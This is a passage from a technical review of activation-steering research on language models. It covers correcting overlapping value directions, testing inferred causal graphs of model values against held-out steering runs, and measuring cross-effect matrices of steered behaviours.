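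To test a direction, they generated a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question. A language model, DeepSeek, then judged which answer put more emphasis on each of the four values. It voted three times per comparison, with the answers in random order, and ties counted as half. The net steering effect is

(how often the steered answer wins on the target value) − (how often it wins on the other values, on average).

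A win rate of 50 per cent means steering made no overall difference. If steering makes every value win 65 per cent of the time, the net effect is also zero, because the researcher cannot control which value rises.

The directions overlapped heavily. These are the cosines between them in Llama-3.2-3B:

| | Accuracy | Technology and economics | Social justice | Future ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
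| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Technology and economics | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Social justice | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Future ethics | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

One shared component accounts for 77 per cent of the variation among the four directions. Pan and colleagues interpret it as a general shift towards being opinionated.

We can see how the correction works with two directions, d₁ and d₂, of length 1 and with a cosine of 0.7. Adding α₁ units of the first and α₂ units of the second moves the activation by α₁ + 0.7α₂ along d₁ and by 0.7α₁ + α₂ along d₂. Uncorrected steering towards the first value uses α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0. This moves the activation by 1 along d₁ but also by 0.7 along d₂, so 70 per cent of the push leaks. To remove the leak, we require

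α₁ + 0.7α₂ = 1 and 0.7α₁ + α₂ = 0.

The second equation gives α₂ = −0.7α₁. Substituting this into the first gives 0.51α₁ = 1, so α₁ = 1.96 and α₂ = −1.37. The researcher therefore adds more of the first direction and subtracts some of the second. With more values, the coefficients are α = G⁻¹w, where G is the matrix of overlaps and w lists the desired movement along each direction.

Pan and colleagues applied this to 200 questions. The table also includes directions found by taking the main axis of variation among the activation differences (principal component) and directions from classifiers trained to detect a value (detection).

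| Directions | Corrected? | Win rate, target value | Win rate, other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | +5.9% |
| Contrast | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | +14.0% |
| Principal component | No | 53.3% | 49.6% | +3.7% |
| Principal component | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | +7.8% |
| Detection | No | 55.5% | 49.7% | +5.8% |

The correction more than doubled the net effect of the contrast directions. It also helped in other settings. The net effect of contrast directions rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per cent in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, from 2.5 to 7.2 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 2.5 to 14.2 per cent on a separate set of medical ethics questions. With eight climate values instead of four, steering had a net effect of −3.5 per cent without the correction and +9.0 per cent with it. The correction did worse than uncorrected steering at raising two nearly parallel values together,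 such as social justice and future ethics.

A plain instruction did at least as well. "Please emphasize" followed by the name of the value had a net effect of 16.9 per cent on the same 200 questions, which is not significantly different from 14.0 per cent. On a subset of 50 questions, the net effects of three wordings ranged from 12.6 to 29.2 per cent, and a full persona had the strongest effect. Combining the "Please emphasize" wording with corrected steering at half strength gave a net effect of 27.7 per cent on 100 questions, and the text was about as fluent as with corrected steering alone.

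Someone testing a causal graph should read the 14.0 per cent with caution, because most of the gain came from lowering the other values' win rates. The target's win rate rose by only 1.6 points, while the average for the other values fell by 6.5, to well below 50 per cent. This is an improvement for a stakeholder who wants an answer focused on one value. But an intervention that left the other values alone would keep their win rates at 50 per cent, and by that standard the uncorrected directions did better on average. Under the corrected social justice direction, the other values won only 37 per cent of comparisons, so a researcher might wrongly draw negative arrows from social justice to all three. Some of the fall may come from the format, since a short answer with more about justice has less room for anything else.

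The gain from correction may come partly from the corrected vector's greater length. In the two-direction example, the corrected vector has length √1.96 = 1.4, compared with 1 for the uncorrected one. For social justice in the matrix above, the corrected vector is about 2.2 times as long at the same α. Pan and colleagues varied α on a small sample of 20 questions, and uncorrected steering at α = 45 had almost the same net effect (11.7 per cent) as corrected steering at α = 26 (10.4 per cent). Comparing the two methods at equal vector lengths would show how much of the gain comes from the change of direction.

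The choice of judge is a smaller concern. DeepSeek and GPT-4o often disagreed about single comparisons but gave nearly identical net effects for corrected contrast steering. Human annotators labelled 240 comparisons and also found that the correction made steering more specific to the target value. On that value, they chose the steered answer 33 per cent of the time with the correction and 15 per cent without it. On the other values, they chose it 14 per cent of the time with the correction and 12 per cent without it.

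### Why clean geometry doesn't guarantee clean behaviour

The correction ensures that the push has no component along the other directions at one layer, but the later layers that process the result aren't linear. Pan and colleagues found that a linear approximation of the effects was accurate only for pushes below 1 per cent of the activation's length, whereas useful steering required about 15 per cent. Corrected steering also had a larger net effect on questions that already involved the target value (21.5 per cent) than on the rest (8.2 per cent).

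A direction is also only a proxy for a value, and different methods can find different directions for the same value. The classifiers in Pan and colleagues' study could tell fairly well whether a question involved a value, with an average F1 of 0.77. Their directions hardly overlap with one another, which is a useful property for steering one value at a time. But in Llama-3.1-8B, each had a cosine of only 0.01 to 0.09 with the contrast direction for the same value. Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value are not those that steer it.

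"Causally inert", the paper's description of the detection directions, is too strong. They had a net effect of 5.8 per cent in the smaller Llama model, about the same as uncorrected contrast directions, although the effect was close to zero in the larger one. The two kinds of direction do differ, perhaps simply because the classifiers learned which values a question raises, while the contrast directions capture how the model answers when it has a persona. Whatever the reason, zero movement along a direction labelled "future ethics" doesn't mean that the model's emphasis on future ethics will stay the same. The correction also does nothing for values that the researcher left out of the matrix.

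An overlap might also be part of the effect under test, which is an even harder problem. Suppose a model derives concern for future generations from concern for justice in its early layers. The justice direction will then contain some future ethics by the middle layers, where the researcher steers. The correction would remove this along with any accidental overlap, and the test would miss a real arrow. If future ethics still rises under corrected steering, that is fairly good evidence for an arrow, since the push contained none of the future ethics direction, but an arrow may exist even if it doesn't rise.

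In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three small models along two axes from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. The models chose between two options in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. Steering along one axis also shifted the other, whether the researchers used activations, prompts or both. The two axes are also correlated among people. The models may have learned a real dependence between the axes, or only that the two tend to go together in text. Learning the association in text would be enough to produce overlapping directions in the activations and similar side effects from prompts.

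### Controls for a steering experiment

Before interpreting a change in B, a researcher should confirm that A moved in the intended direction. A good net effect doesn't establish this. When Pan and colleagues steered towards future ethics with the corrected contrast direction, the steered answers won only 48.8 per cent of comparisons on future ethics. The net effect was still positive, at 2.7 per cent, because the other values fell further. Researchers can't use those runs to learn how future ethics affects anything else. It's better to use the average over all runs to judge whether A moved than to discard the runs in which it didn't, because discarding them favours interventions that move everything. A review cited in *Making inferential leaps* (2022), a psychology article that draws on Eronen's paper, found that most manipulations in its field had no validation or were only checked against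 related measures. The check should also cover the variables that weren't meant to change.

Random directions show what any disturbance of the same size would do. The researcher draws, for example, 19 random vectors, scales them to the length of the steering vector, and adds them at the same layer. If the steering vector were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of changing B more than all 19 do. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.01, so a random vector barely overlaps with any value direction. If it still changes B, the cause is probably general disruption. Pan and colleagues' comparison doesn't include random directions. For their directions, it would also be useful to steer along the average of all four, to show how much of each effect comes from general opinionatedness. With SAE features, the equivalent of adding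 random vectors is to amplify randomly chosen features by the same factor.

Steering that is too strong ruins the text, which changes the scores. Pan and colleagues saw this with a method that projects activations onto a subspace. At higher strengths, the model wrote repetitive or incoherent answers and all four value scores dropped to nearly zero. Counting changed scores would treat this as a change in four values. Researchers therefore need to raise the strength in steps, measure text quality at each step, and stay below the point where it drops. In Pan and colleagues' main setting, GPT-4o rated fluency at 4.16 out of 5 without steering, 3.98 with uncorrected steering, and 4.00 with corrected steering. Average perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 2.27 to 2.48 and 2.60, respectively. These losses in quality are small. An effect that appears only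 at strengths where the losses are large is weak evidence about the model's values.

A model can produce fluent text from activations that it would never produce without steering, and a graph that holds only for such activations is of little use. One simple check is to compare the length of the steering vector with that of the activation. Pan and colleagues set this ratio at about 15 per cent. With Kang and colleagues' 100-fold amplification, a feature that normally contributes 1 per cent of an activation's length would contribute as much as the entire activation. Checking length isn't enough, because a short steering vector can also create an unusual combination of values. The corrected vector in the two-direction example, for instance, adds one value and subtracts another that normally rises with it. To detect unusual combinations, a researcher can record activations on ordinary prompts,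 including some that express the target value, and measure how far each steered activation lies from its nearest neighbours among them. If that distance is much greater than the usual distance between ordinary activations, the researcher should reduce the steering strength or use a different intervention.

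## Scoring a value graph on held-out steering runs

Kang and colleagues tested their graphs on 25 new roles and the held-out questions. For role prompts, they compared each new role with a baseline role. For SAE features, they kept the baseline role and amplified one feature at a time. They computed the successor and non-successor rates for the inferred graphs and for the graph GPT-4o wrote. Each difference in the table is the successor rate minus the non-successor rate.

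| Model and tool | Inferred graph: successors | Non-successors | Difference | GPT-4o graph: successors | Non-successors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 0.69 | 0.56 | +0.13 | 0.51 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Gemma, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | +0.06 | 0.43 | 0.53 | −0.10 |
| Llama, role prompts | 0.57 | 0.47 | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Llama, SAE features | 0.74 | 0.46 | +0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.06 |

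In all four tests, successors changed more often than non-successors in the inferred graph, but less often than non-successors in GPT-4o's graph. The inferred graphs therefore seem to contain some information about which values change in the same runs. This information carries over to new questions and, for the role prompts, to new roles.

The graphs provide little information about which values steering will change. Suppose we use a graph to predict that every successor will change and no non-successor will, and we weight the two groups equally. The accuracy is then 50 per cent plus half the difference in the table. This gives 53 to 64 per cent for the inferred graphs and 45 to 48 per cent for GPT-4o's, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

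Kang and colleagues point out that their lowest successor rate, 0.57, is higher than GPT-4o's highest, 0.51. But non-successors changed at about the same rate (0.56) under Gemma's role prompts, so 0.57 isn't impressive by itself.

The paper gives no intervals for these rates. Each rate is based on at most 25 roles or 25 features, so a single feature makes up at least 4 per cent of the runs for any value. If two features had behaved differently, the difference of 0.06 for Gemma's SAE features could have disappeared. The difference of 0.28 for Llama's features is harder to attribute to chance. The four tests are also not independent, because they share questions, roles and, within each model, the graph. An early preprint of the paper, with ten values instead of 17, reports the same pattern, but it seems to come from largely the same experiment.

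### Comparisons with other graphs

Kang and colleagues tried several other reference graphs. The ones that Gemma and Llama wrote did about as badly as GPT-4o's. The researchers built another from ValueBench, which groups its values under broader headings, by treating values under the same heading as causally related. The inferred graphs generally did better than this one too, except in some role-prompt tests, where the ValueBench graph's results were unstable because it has few links.

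The published version of the paper adds a survey of people, with 47 valid responses. Participants were given a definition of each value. For each of the 136 pairs of values, they chose whether the first directly causes the second, the second directly causes the first, or neither. The paper reports similar results for a graph built from these answers, so the inferred graphs beat this one as well.

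None of these comparisons includes a baseline without a graph, so they can't show whether either graph is useful. Petersen compares them to testing a new fertiliser against an established one. If plants grow taller with the new one, it may be better, but without a plot that gets no fertiliser, the test can't show whether either one helps. The reference graphs here aren't established, since nobody had shown that they predict anything about these models. The inferred graphs also had an advantage, because the algorithm fitted them to data from the same model.

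The other model's graph would be a more informative comparison. Researchers could score Gemma's graph on Llama's runs, and Llama's on Gemma's, without collecting new data. If Gemma's graph predicted Llama's changes nearly as well as Llama's own graph did, the two models would seem to share some structure that GPT-4o's graph lacks. If Gemma's graph did no better than GPT-4o's, the results would mainly show that a graph fitted to one model doesn't predict another model's changes well.

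### Why values might change together

The successor rate counts joint changes regardless of their cause, so a role that directly changes both Achievement and Economic counts as a success for an arrow between them. The rate also contains very little information about an arrow's direction. Suppose Achievement changes in 10 of 25 runs, Economic changes in 20, and both change in 9. The arrow Achievement → Economic then scores 9/10 = 0.90, and the reverse arrow scores 9/20 = 0.45. Both fractions have the same numerator, so the arrow pointing to the value that changes more often scores higher. The two values aren't clearly related in this example, since independent changes would coincide in eight runs on average.

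How often a value changes can hint at causal direction. In a true chain, later values change more often because they respond to every intervention further up. But a value measured by more questions also changes more often, because more of its answers can flip.

Counting joint changes is reasonable for one purpose. Kang and colleagues suggest that someone who has steered a model and measured only one value could use the graph to guess what happened to the others. That person doesn't need to know what caused the changes. But a table of correlations from the data used to build the graph would serve the same purpose, and could also rank the other 16 values instead of just dividing them into two groups. The arrows improve the forecast only if the graph predicts better than that table.

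**Values that change easily.** Kang and colleagues don't compare their graphs with a forecast based only on how often each value changes. Suppose some values change in 70 per cent of runs and the rest in 40 per cent, whichever value the researcher is trying to steer. If two thirds of a graph's successors are changeable, but only one third of its non-successors, then successors will change in 60 per cent of runs and non-successors in 50 per cent. That is the difference reported for Llama's role prompts, and it can arise without any value affecting another.

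The PC algorithm could well produce such a graph. The published paper names Fisher's Z, a test of partial correlations, as the independence test; the early preprint didn't name one. Noise weakens correlations, so values that respond strongly to the settings will tend to get more links than values whose scores are mostly noise. The same mechanism could explain why GPT-4o's graph does slightly worse than a coin toss. A graph unrelated to the model should have differences around zero, but they could all be negative if its arrows happen to point to values that rarely change. A forecast of this kind was hard to beat in Ong and colleagues' measurements, so it could account for much of the result here.

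The test used new roles but the same 25 SAE features that were used to produce the data for the graph. If a feature moved Empathy and Religious together in those data, the algorithm may have linked them, and the same feature would probably move both again in the test. This reuse might partly explain the large difference for Llama's features. It can't be the only explanation, because Gemma's features were also reused and produced the smallest difference.

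The features' effects repeat across the building and test data. For each feature and value, Kang and colleagues compared the shares of roles in which the feature raised the score, lowered it or left it unchanged in the two sets. The average cosine similarity per feature was between 0.75 and 0.94 for Gemma and between 0.79 and 0.99 for Llama. However, this measure can be high even when a feature's main effect reverses. If a feature raised a value in 50 per cent of roles and lowered it in 20 per cent, and the test data reversed those shares, the similarity would still be 0.76. But if the effects are as stable as they appear, anyone who knows which feature is active can look up its earlier effects without using a graph. A fairer test would be to build the graph from 15 of the features and score it on the other ten.

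A held-out score may be based on only about six answers, which seem fairly noisy. When the researchers judged each model's written thought and its yes-or-no answer separately, the two disagreed in 18 to 20 per cent of Gemma's responses and 15 per cent of Llama's. As calculated earlier, if one answer in ten flips by chance, nearly half of six-question scores will contain a flip without any steering, which is close to the non-successor rates in the table.

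Noise of this kind makes a graph look worse than it is. Suppose chance alone changes a score in 40 per cent of runs. Steering can then add a visible change only in the remaining 60 per cent, so a difference of 0.13 in the table corresponds to a difference of 0.13/0.6 = 0.22 in how often steering itself changed the scores. For Llama's features, 0.28 would become 0.47. The published rates are therefore not enough to tell whether the inferred graphs are considerably better than their scores suggest or got those scores because the values change easily.

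### Explaining the misses

Non-successors changed in about half of the runs. Kang and colleagues attribute this to steering that also moves values other than the intended one, which in turn changes those values' successors. This is very likely true, but if a role can move a non-successor directly, it can also move a successor directly, and some of the graph's correct predictions are then accidental.

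The number of values a role changes is unclear. If the reported average of 14.6 for Gemma held in the test, each of the other values should have changed in about (14.6 − 1)/16 = 85 per cent of the runs where one value changed, and in more if some roles changed many values and others few. But the rates in the table are 69 and 56 per cent. The average probably comes from different runs or uses a different definition of a change.

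The researchers also conclude that SAE steering is more precise than role prompts, partly because it changed non-successors less often (0.51 compared with 0.56 in Gemma, and 0.46 compared with 0.47 in Llama). The difference in Llama is negligible. In Gemma, SAE steering reduced the rate of change even more for successors (0.57 compared with 0.69), so it seems to have caused fewer changes of every kind. With GPT-4o's graph as the reference, SAE steering looks less precise than role prompts in Llama (0.55 compared with 0.50), so any conclusion about precision drawn from these rates depends on which graph is right.

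Successors failed to change in 26 to 43 per cent of cases. Kang and colleagues suggest that other values pushed the successor the opposite way or that the effect faded along the path. Both reasons are plausible, but together with the explanation that non-successors change because the steering affected another value, they can explain away almost any result.

Researchers could test both explanations on the existing data. If effects fade, values one arrow away should change more often than values three arrows away. If effects cancel, a successor should change more often in runs where the changes in all the values that affect it push it the same way. Testing the second prediction requires a sign on each arrow.

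### Do the models' values have a different structure from people's?

Kang and colleagues compare the value structures of Gemma and Llama with GPT-4o's graph and conclude that they differ from the human one. That follows only if GPT-4o's graph is right about people, which nobody has tested on people. The prompt gave GPT-4o four arrows as examples and cited Schwartz's theory, but the theory has no variables such as Anxiety Disorder or Social Cynicism, so GPT-4o had to fill in much of the graph from common sense.

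The survey is better evidence because it involves people, but it collected their opinions about what causes what, and people may be wrong about this even in their own case. A direct comparison would involve asking human volunteers the same ValueBench questions and running the same algorithm on their scores. If the human graph predicted the models' changes as badly as GPT-4o's graph did, the conclusion would have better support, although the algorithm's other weaknesses would affect both graphs.

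Some studies compare models with human data, and their results are mixed. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tested seven models, including the Llama model that Kang and colleagues used. They told each model to imagine being a person who greatly values one thing, such as power, and gave it Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. They repeated each prompt 100 times for each of the ten values and mixed the answers into simulated populations. They then drew a two-dimensional map of the values from the correlations between them, and rotated and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. Llama scored between 79 and 83 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, depending on how they mixed the population.

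This is a good match, but part of it may come from the prompts, which used Schwartz's own descriptions of the values. A model could reproduce much of the human pattern just by recognising which questionnaire items resemble the descriptions. Even randomly placed points would also score above zero, because one map is fitted to the other.

Studies of models' internals point both ways as well:

- *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) took the component that a model's unprompted and prompted directions for each value have in common. The ten components formed groups consistent with Schwartz's circle, and two dimensions captured 72.5 per cent of their variation. What was left after removing the common part didn't form a circle.
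- *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found similar directions for values in the same broad group, as the theory predicts, but also for some opposed pairs, such as security and self-direction.

Psychological factors derived from the models' answers overlap partly with human values. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), a factor called Social Responsibility correlated at 0.65 with Benevolence, and Self-Competence at 0.66 with Achievement. A Rationality factor correlated below 0.5 with each of Schwartz's values.

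*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses respondents to the World Values Survey as its human baseline, sorts them into five types, and concludes that models' values differ from people's. This conclusion is about how strong each value is. Whether a model ranks values as people do doesn't determine whether it has the same causal graph. For example, a model could rank Security far higher than most people do and still have the same graph.

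None of this directly contradicts Kang and colleagues, because correlations that match human ones can come from a different causal graph. But it makes GPT-4o's graph weak evidence for their conclusion. Their results support the narrower claim that graphs fitted to Gemma and Llama predict joint changes in those models better than graphs that people or language models wrote from general knowledge.

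### A better test on the same data

Kang and colleagues have published their code and data. Their comparison of features across roles suggests that they also scored the test roles with each feature active. Those scores would allow a much stronger test with few new runs.

1. **Compare each role with itself.** Score every test role with and without a feature, on the same questions. The role's own effect then drops out, and 25 roles with 25 features give up to 625 comparisons instead of 25.

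2. **Choose isolated interventions without looking at the graph.** For each value, use the building data to find features that move it in a consistent direction and move the other 16 values least on average. This choice treats successors and non-successors alike, so it doesn't favour the graph. If no feature qualifies, leave the value out as a steering target. The researchers also wrote direct instructions, such as "You are inclined to the value of" followed by a value and its definition, and a version with "disinclined". Subtracting the scores under the second from those under the first removes any effect that both wordings share. Neither tool is always stronger. In Gemma, features raised values more effectively than instructions but lowered them less effectively, and in Llama it was the other way round.

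3. **Measure the noise.** Repeat the unsteered roles to set the threshold for a change. This is the one step that certainly needs new runs.

4. **Predict signs.** Estimate a number for each arrow by regressing every value on its direct causes in the building data, then multiply along the paths to get the predicted direction for each successor. Signs should be worth predicting, because the effects are fairly consistent. Averaged over features, the less common direction accounted for only 2 to 22 per cent of roles, depending on the value. When a feature changed several answers about one value, about one change in five went against the rest.

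5. **Compare with both baselines.** These are shuffled copies of the graph and a forecast from each value's usual change, including its usual direction. The correlation table is a useful third.

6. **Give intervals.** Resample whole roles and whole features, as with the edges of the graph, and recompute every rate and every difference from a baseline.

Suppose, for example, that the features chosen for Understanding raise it in 80 comparisons, and the graph predicts that Empathy will rise too. Empathy rises in 44 of them, falls in 12 and doesn't change in 24. The original score would count the 56 changes in either direction as successes, or 70 per cent, while the signed score would count only the 44 rises, or 55 per cent. If Empathy rises in 45 per cent of comparisons with features chosen for other values, the graph's signed score is 10 percentage points above the second baseline. The researcher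 averages these gains over all successors and counts how many shuffled graphs do as well.

Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, developed the shuffling idea for a related check that needs no steering. They count how many of the independences implied by a graph are contradicted by the data, then repeat the count for many copies with shuffled names. The p-value is the share of copies with no more contradictions than the original. Shuffling preserves the number of implied independences and the number of variables each test holds fixed, so the tests are equally hard for a sparse graph and its copies. In their experiments, graphs from experts and from algorithms were often no better than the shuffled copies.

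They also check whether the test can fail at all. If many shuffled copies imply exactly the same independences as the original, the data can't distinguish them, and passing or failing means little. In the extreme case, a graph that links every pair of the 17 values implies no independences, so no data can contradict it. Researchers could run both checks on the held-out scores for Gemma and Llama. A pass still wouldn't prove that the arrows are causal, because roles that move many values can also produce the pattern of dependence that a graph implies.

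The intervals can follow the method of Ong and colleagues, who resampled whole steering directions. For the side effects that their forecaster expected to be largest in Gemma-3-4B, the interval for the share of signs predicted correctly was 63 to 72 per cent. The accuracy of always guessing the same sign fell outside that interval. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) adds a control for general disruption. When a model was steered along a direction for how good or bad an outcome is, 3.8 per cent of its actions changed, with an interval of 2.4 to 5.4 per cent. Steering along each of eight control directions of equal length changed at most 1 per cent.

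With 25 features, the improved test may leave only one or two isolated interventions for some values, and the intervals could be too wide to separate the graph from its baselines. The remedy is to add more of the autoencoders' many thousands of features. The researchers chose these 25 for their response to the words "your values", so others may be better at moving one value at a time.

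## Measuring every effect directly, and under several kinds of intervention

Researchers who can steer each value separately don't need a graph to find out what else changes. They can steer one value at a time, score all of them each time, and put the results in a cross-effect matrix, where the entry in row A and column B is the measured change in B from steering A. A proposed graph then has to match the matrix. Two studies from 2026 measured large matrices like this for behaviours and personality traits rather than Schwartz's values, but the same complications will probably apply to a value graph.

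### What a graph predicts about the matrix

Take the earlier chain A → B → C, where each point of A raises B by 0.5 and each point of B lowers C by 0.4. If steering raises its target by one point and touches nothing else directly, the matrix is:

| Steered | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) uses the general formula for networks of genes. If G is the table of direct effects and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the total effects are

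R = I + G + G² + G³ + … = (I − G)⁻¹.

G² contains the effects along paths of two arrows, G³ those along paths of three, and so on. Solving the formula for G gives G = I − R⁻¹. In the example, this gives a direct effect of zero from A to C, although the entry in R is −0.2, so the analyst can tell that A acts on C only through B.

The calculation requires each intervention to act directly on a known target and on nothing else. This is reasonable for genes, because the tool that switches off one gene rarely affects another. But a steering direction that changes two values at once will produce false arrows.

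In an acyclic graph, no variable can be a successor of its own successor. The graph therefore also predicts, without any calculation, that if steering A changes B, steering B will not change A.

### 67 behaviours in three models

Ong and colleagues measured the effects of steering on 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours range from empathy and humour to persistence in debugging and strictness in refusing requests. The researchers followed the same procedure for each model:

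1. Compute a steering direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it.
2. Find the widest range of steering strengths, from backwards to forwards, over which the text doesn't degenerate.
3. Generate four answers at each of five strengths for 96 prompts. The prompts include coding tasks, complaints from upset customers and borderline harmful requests, because a behaviour such as refusal can only appear if there is something to refuse.
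4. Have another language model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line relating the score to the steering strength. The matrix entry is the average slope multiplied by the width of the range.

For example, if a score rises evenly from 2.0 at the strongest backward setting to 2.4 at the strongest forward one, the entry is 0.4. The full procedure takes about 128,000 answers (67 × 96 × 20) and more than eight million scores per model. A behaviour counted as steerable only if steering moved its own score in the intended direction, which was true of 52, 52 and 47 behaviours in the three models. Steering the others could still have side effects.

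Steering one behaviour often changed others. After correction for multiple testing, 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative. In the same model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only nine.

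Several controls suggest that these effects are real. In a small test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86, and at least 99 of the 100 largest effects kept their sign. A judge from another model family ranked the answers very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93.

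The check against human judgment gave weaker results. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings that a language model had drafted. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores reached the preset target of 0.70 for only four of the 15 behaviours. The matrix reliably records what the language model judge detects, but people might score some of the behaviours differently.

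Prompts produce dense matrices too. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, asked eight models to answer in 13 styles, such as friendly, expert or polite. A judge compared each styled answer with a neutral one of similar length and chose the one that showed more of a given style. On average, 55.8 per cent of the pairs of different styles had a significant side effect of at least 10 percentage points. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was asked to be friendly, the judge chose its answer as the more professional one in only 37.6 per cent of 500 comparisons.

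On average, the similarity between two styles' names explained only 12.9 per cent of the variation in these effects. Anyone who guesses arrows from variable names, as a language model does when it states a graph, may therefore miss most of the structure.

### One pattern behind many effects

A single pattern explains about 64 per cent of the variance in each of Ong and colleagues' matrices. In this pattern, each effect is the product of two numbers, which are how much the steering direction changes a shared factor and how strongly the measured behaviour responds to that factor. Suppose steering initiative changes the factor by 0.8. If giving examples responds by 1 and punchiness by −0.5, the effects are +0.8 and −0.4. A matrix with 52 rows and 67 columns has 3,484 entries, but a pattern of this kind can be described with 52 + 67 = 119 numbers.

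The shared quantity seems to be how elaborate the answer is. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching rise together, while punchiness and minimal answers fall. The judge's habits don't explain this pattern, since the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers accounts for only 9 to 10 per cent of their variance. Answer length isn't the whole explanation either, because the pattern remained just as dominant after the researchers corrected every score for length.

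A graph of these results could have a hidden variable called "elaboration", with arrows to most of the behaviours and few arrows from one behaviour to another. An arrow from initiative to giving examples would be misleading if both rise only because the answer becomes more elaborate. But elaboration can't explain everything, because 43 to 50 per cent of the significant effects kept more than half their size when Ong and colleagues removed the elaboration pattern.

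In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found something similar in an agent that could run code, search the web or ask the user for help. Yap built directions for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. At their best settings, all five made the model ask the user for help less often, even the one for deference. Yap concludes that they mainly affect a single disposition, the model's tendency to act independently or to defer.

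The measurements exaggerate this result. An agent was scored as autonomous if it never asked the user anything and as deferential if it asked at least once, so the two scores are opposites by definition. When steered along the risk-taking direction, the agent also used no tools in 70 per cent of tasks, compared with 38 per cent for the unsteered model. This looks more like general disruption than independence.

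### Forecasting effects without steering

Regular effects may be predictable, and a forecast would be far cheaper than 128,000 answers. Ong and colleagues' forecaster uses only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model. For each behaviour, it learns a probe r, which estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. It also learns a matrix W that predicts those activations from the ones at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast for the effect of steering A on B is

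r_B · (W v_A),

where v_A is the steering direction for A. With only two dimensions, suppose the push arrives at the later layer as (0.8, 0.3) and the probe for B is (0.5, −1). The forecast is then 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1, a small rise in B.

To test the method, the researchers held back a behaviour's measured effects and forecast all its side effects. The rank correlation between forecast and measurement was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine between the two steering directions. Copying the measured effects of the most similar behaviour did better, at 0.47 to 0.52, but requires an existing matrix. Measurement noise limits the correlation for any forecast to about 0.83 to 0.91.

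The forecaster is more useful for predicting signs. Among the tenth of effects that it expected to be largest, it got 68 to 78 per cent of the signs right. This rose to 90 to 97 per cent for those that really were among the largest tenth, but the forecaster had identified only about a fifth of the effects in that largest tenth.

Cosine similarity predicted the correct sign for 66 to 75 per cent of the effects it flagged, which is statistically indistinguishable from the forecaster's accuracy. The forecaster's clearer advantages are that it ranks effects better and covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering direction. For anyone testing a value graph with signed arrows, cosine similarity is another easily computed baseline to beat.

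### Pairs that affect each other

In an acyclic graph, each pair of behaviours can have an effect in only one direction, so 52 behaviours can have at most 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 effects. Gemma-3-12B had 1,370 significant effects among its 52 steerable behaviours, and Qwen2.5-7B had 1,134 among 47, where the limit is 1,081. In both models, some pairs must therefore have significant effects in both directions, which an acyclic graph cannot produce if the interventions are clean.

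In 18 to 26 per cent of these mutual pairs, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Gemma-3-12B had 95 of these opposite-sign pairs, which implies at least 350 mutual pairs in that model.

Most of the opposite-signed pairs held up under a stricter test, which required both effects to be significant with their observed signs. It confirmed 39 of 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 it could check in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B. A forecast based only on the similarity of two directions can't account for these pairs, because A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A, so the forecast would be the same both ways.

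Feedback is one possible explanation. A heater warms a room, and the warmth makes the thermostat turn the heater down, so the two effects have opposite signs. A language model reads its own words as it writes, which could create similar loops. For example, a thorough answer makes more claims, so it has more places to admit uncertainty, and those admissions might lead the model to cut the answer short. Researchers could represent such a loop without a cycle by using separate variables for each part of the answer, with arrows only from earlier parts to later ones.

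A shared cause can't by itself explain why two behaviours affect each other. The researchers decide which behaviour to steer, so the steering doesn't depend on any background cause of both. A shared cause such as elaboration matters only if the steering changes it.

That brings us back to fat-handed interventions. If two steering directions both push on elaboration, each will raise the other's behaviour even if neither behaviour affects the other. To compare this explanation with feedback, we can write M(A,B) for the effect of steering A on B and compute

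L = [M(A,B) × M(B,A)] / [M(A,A) × M(B,B)].

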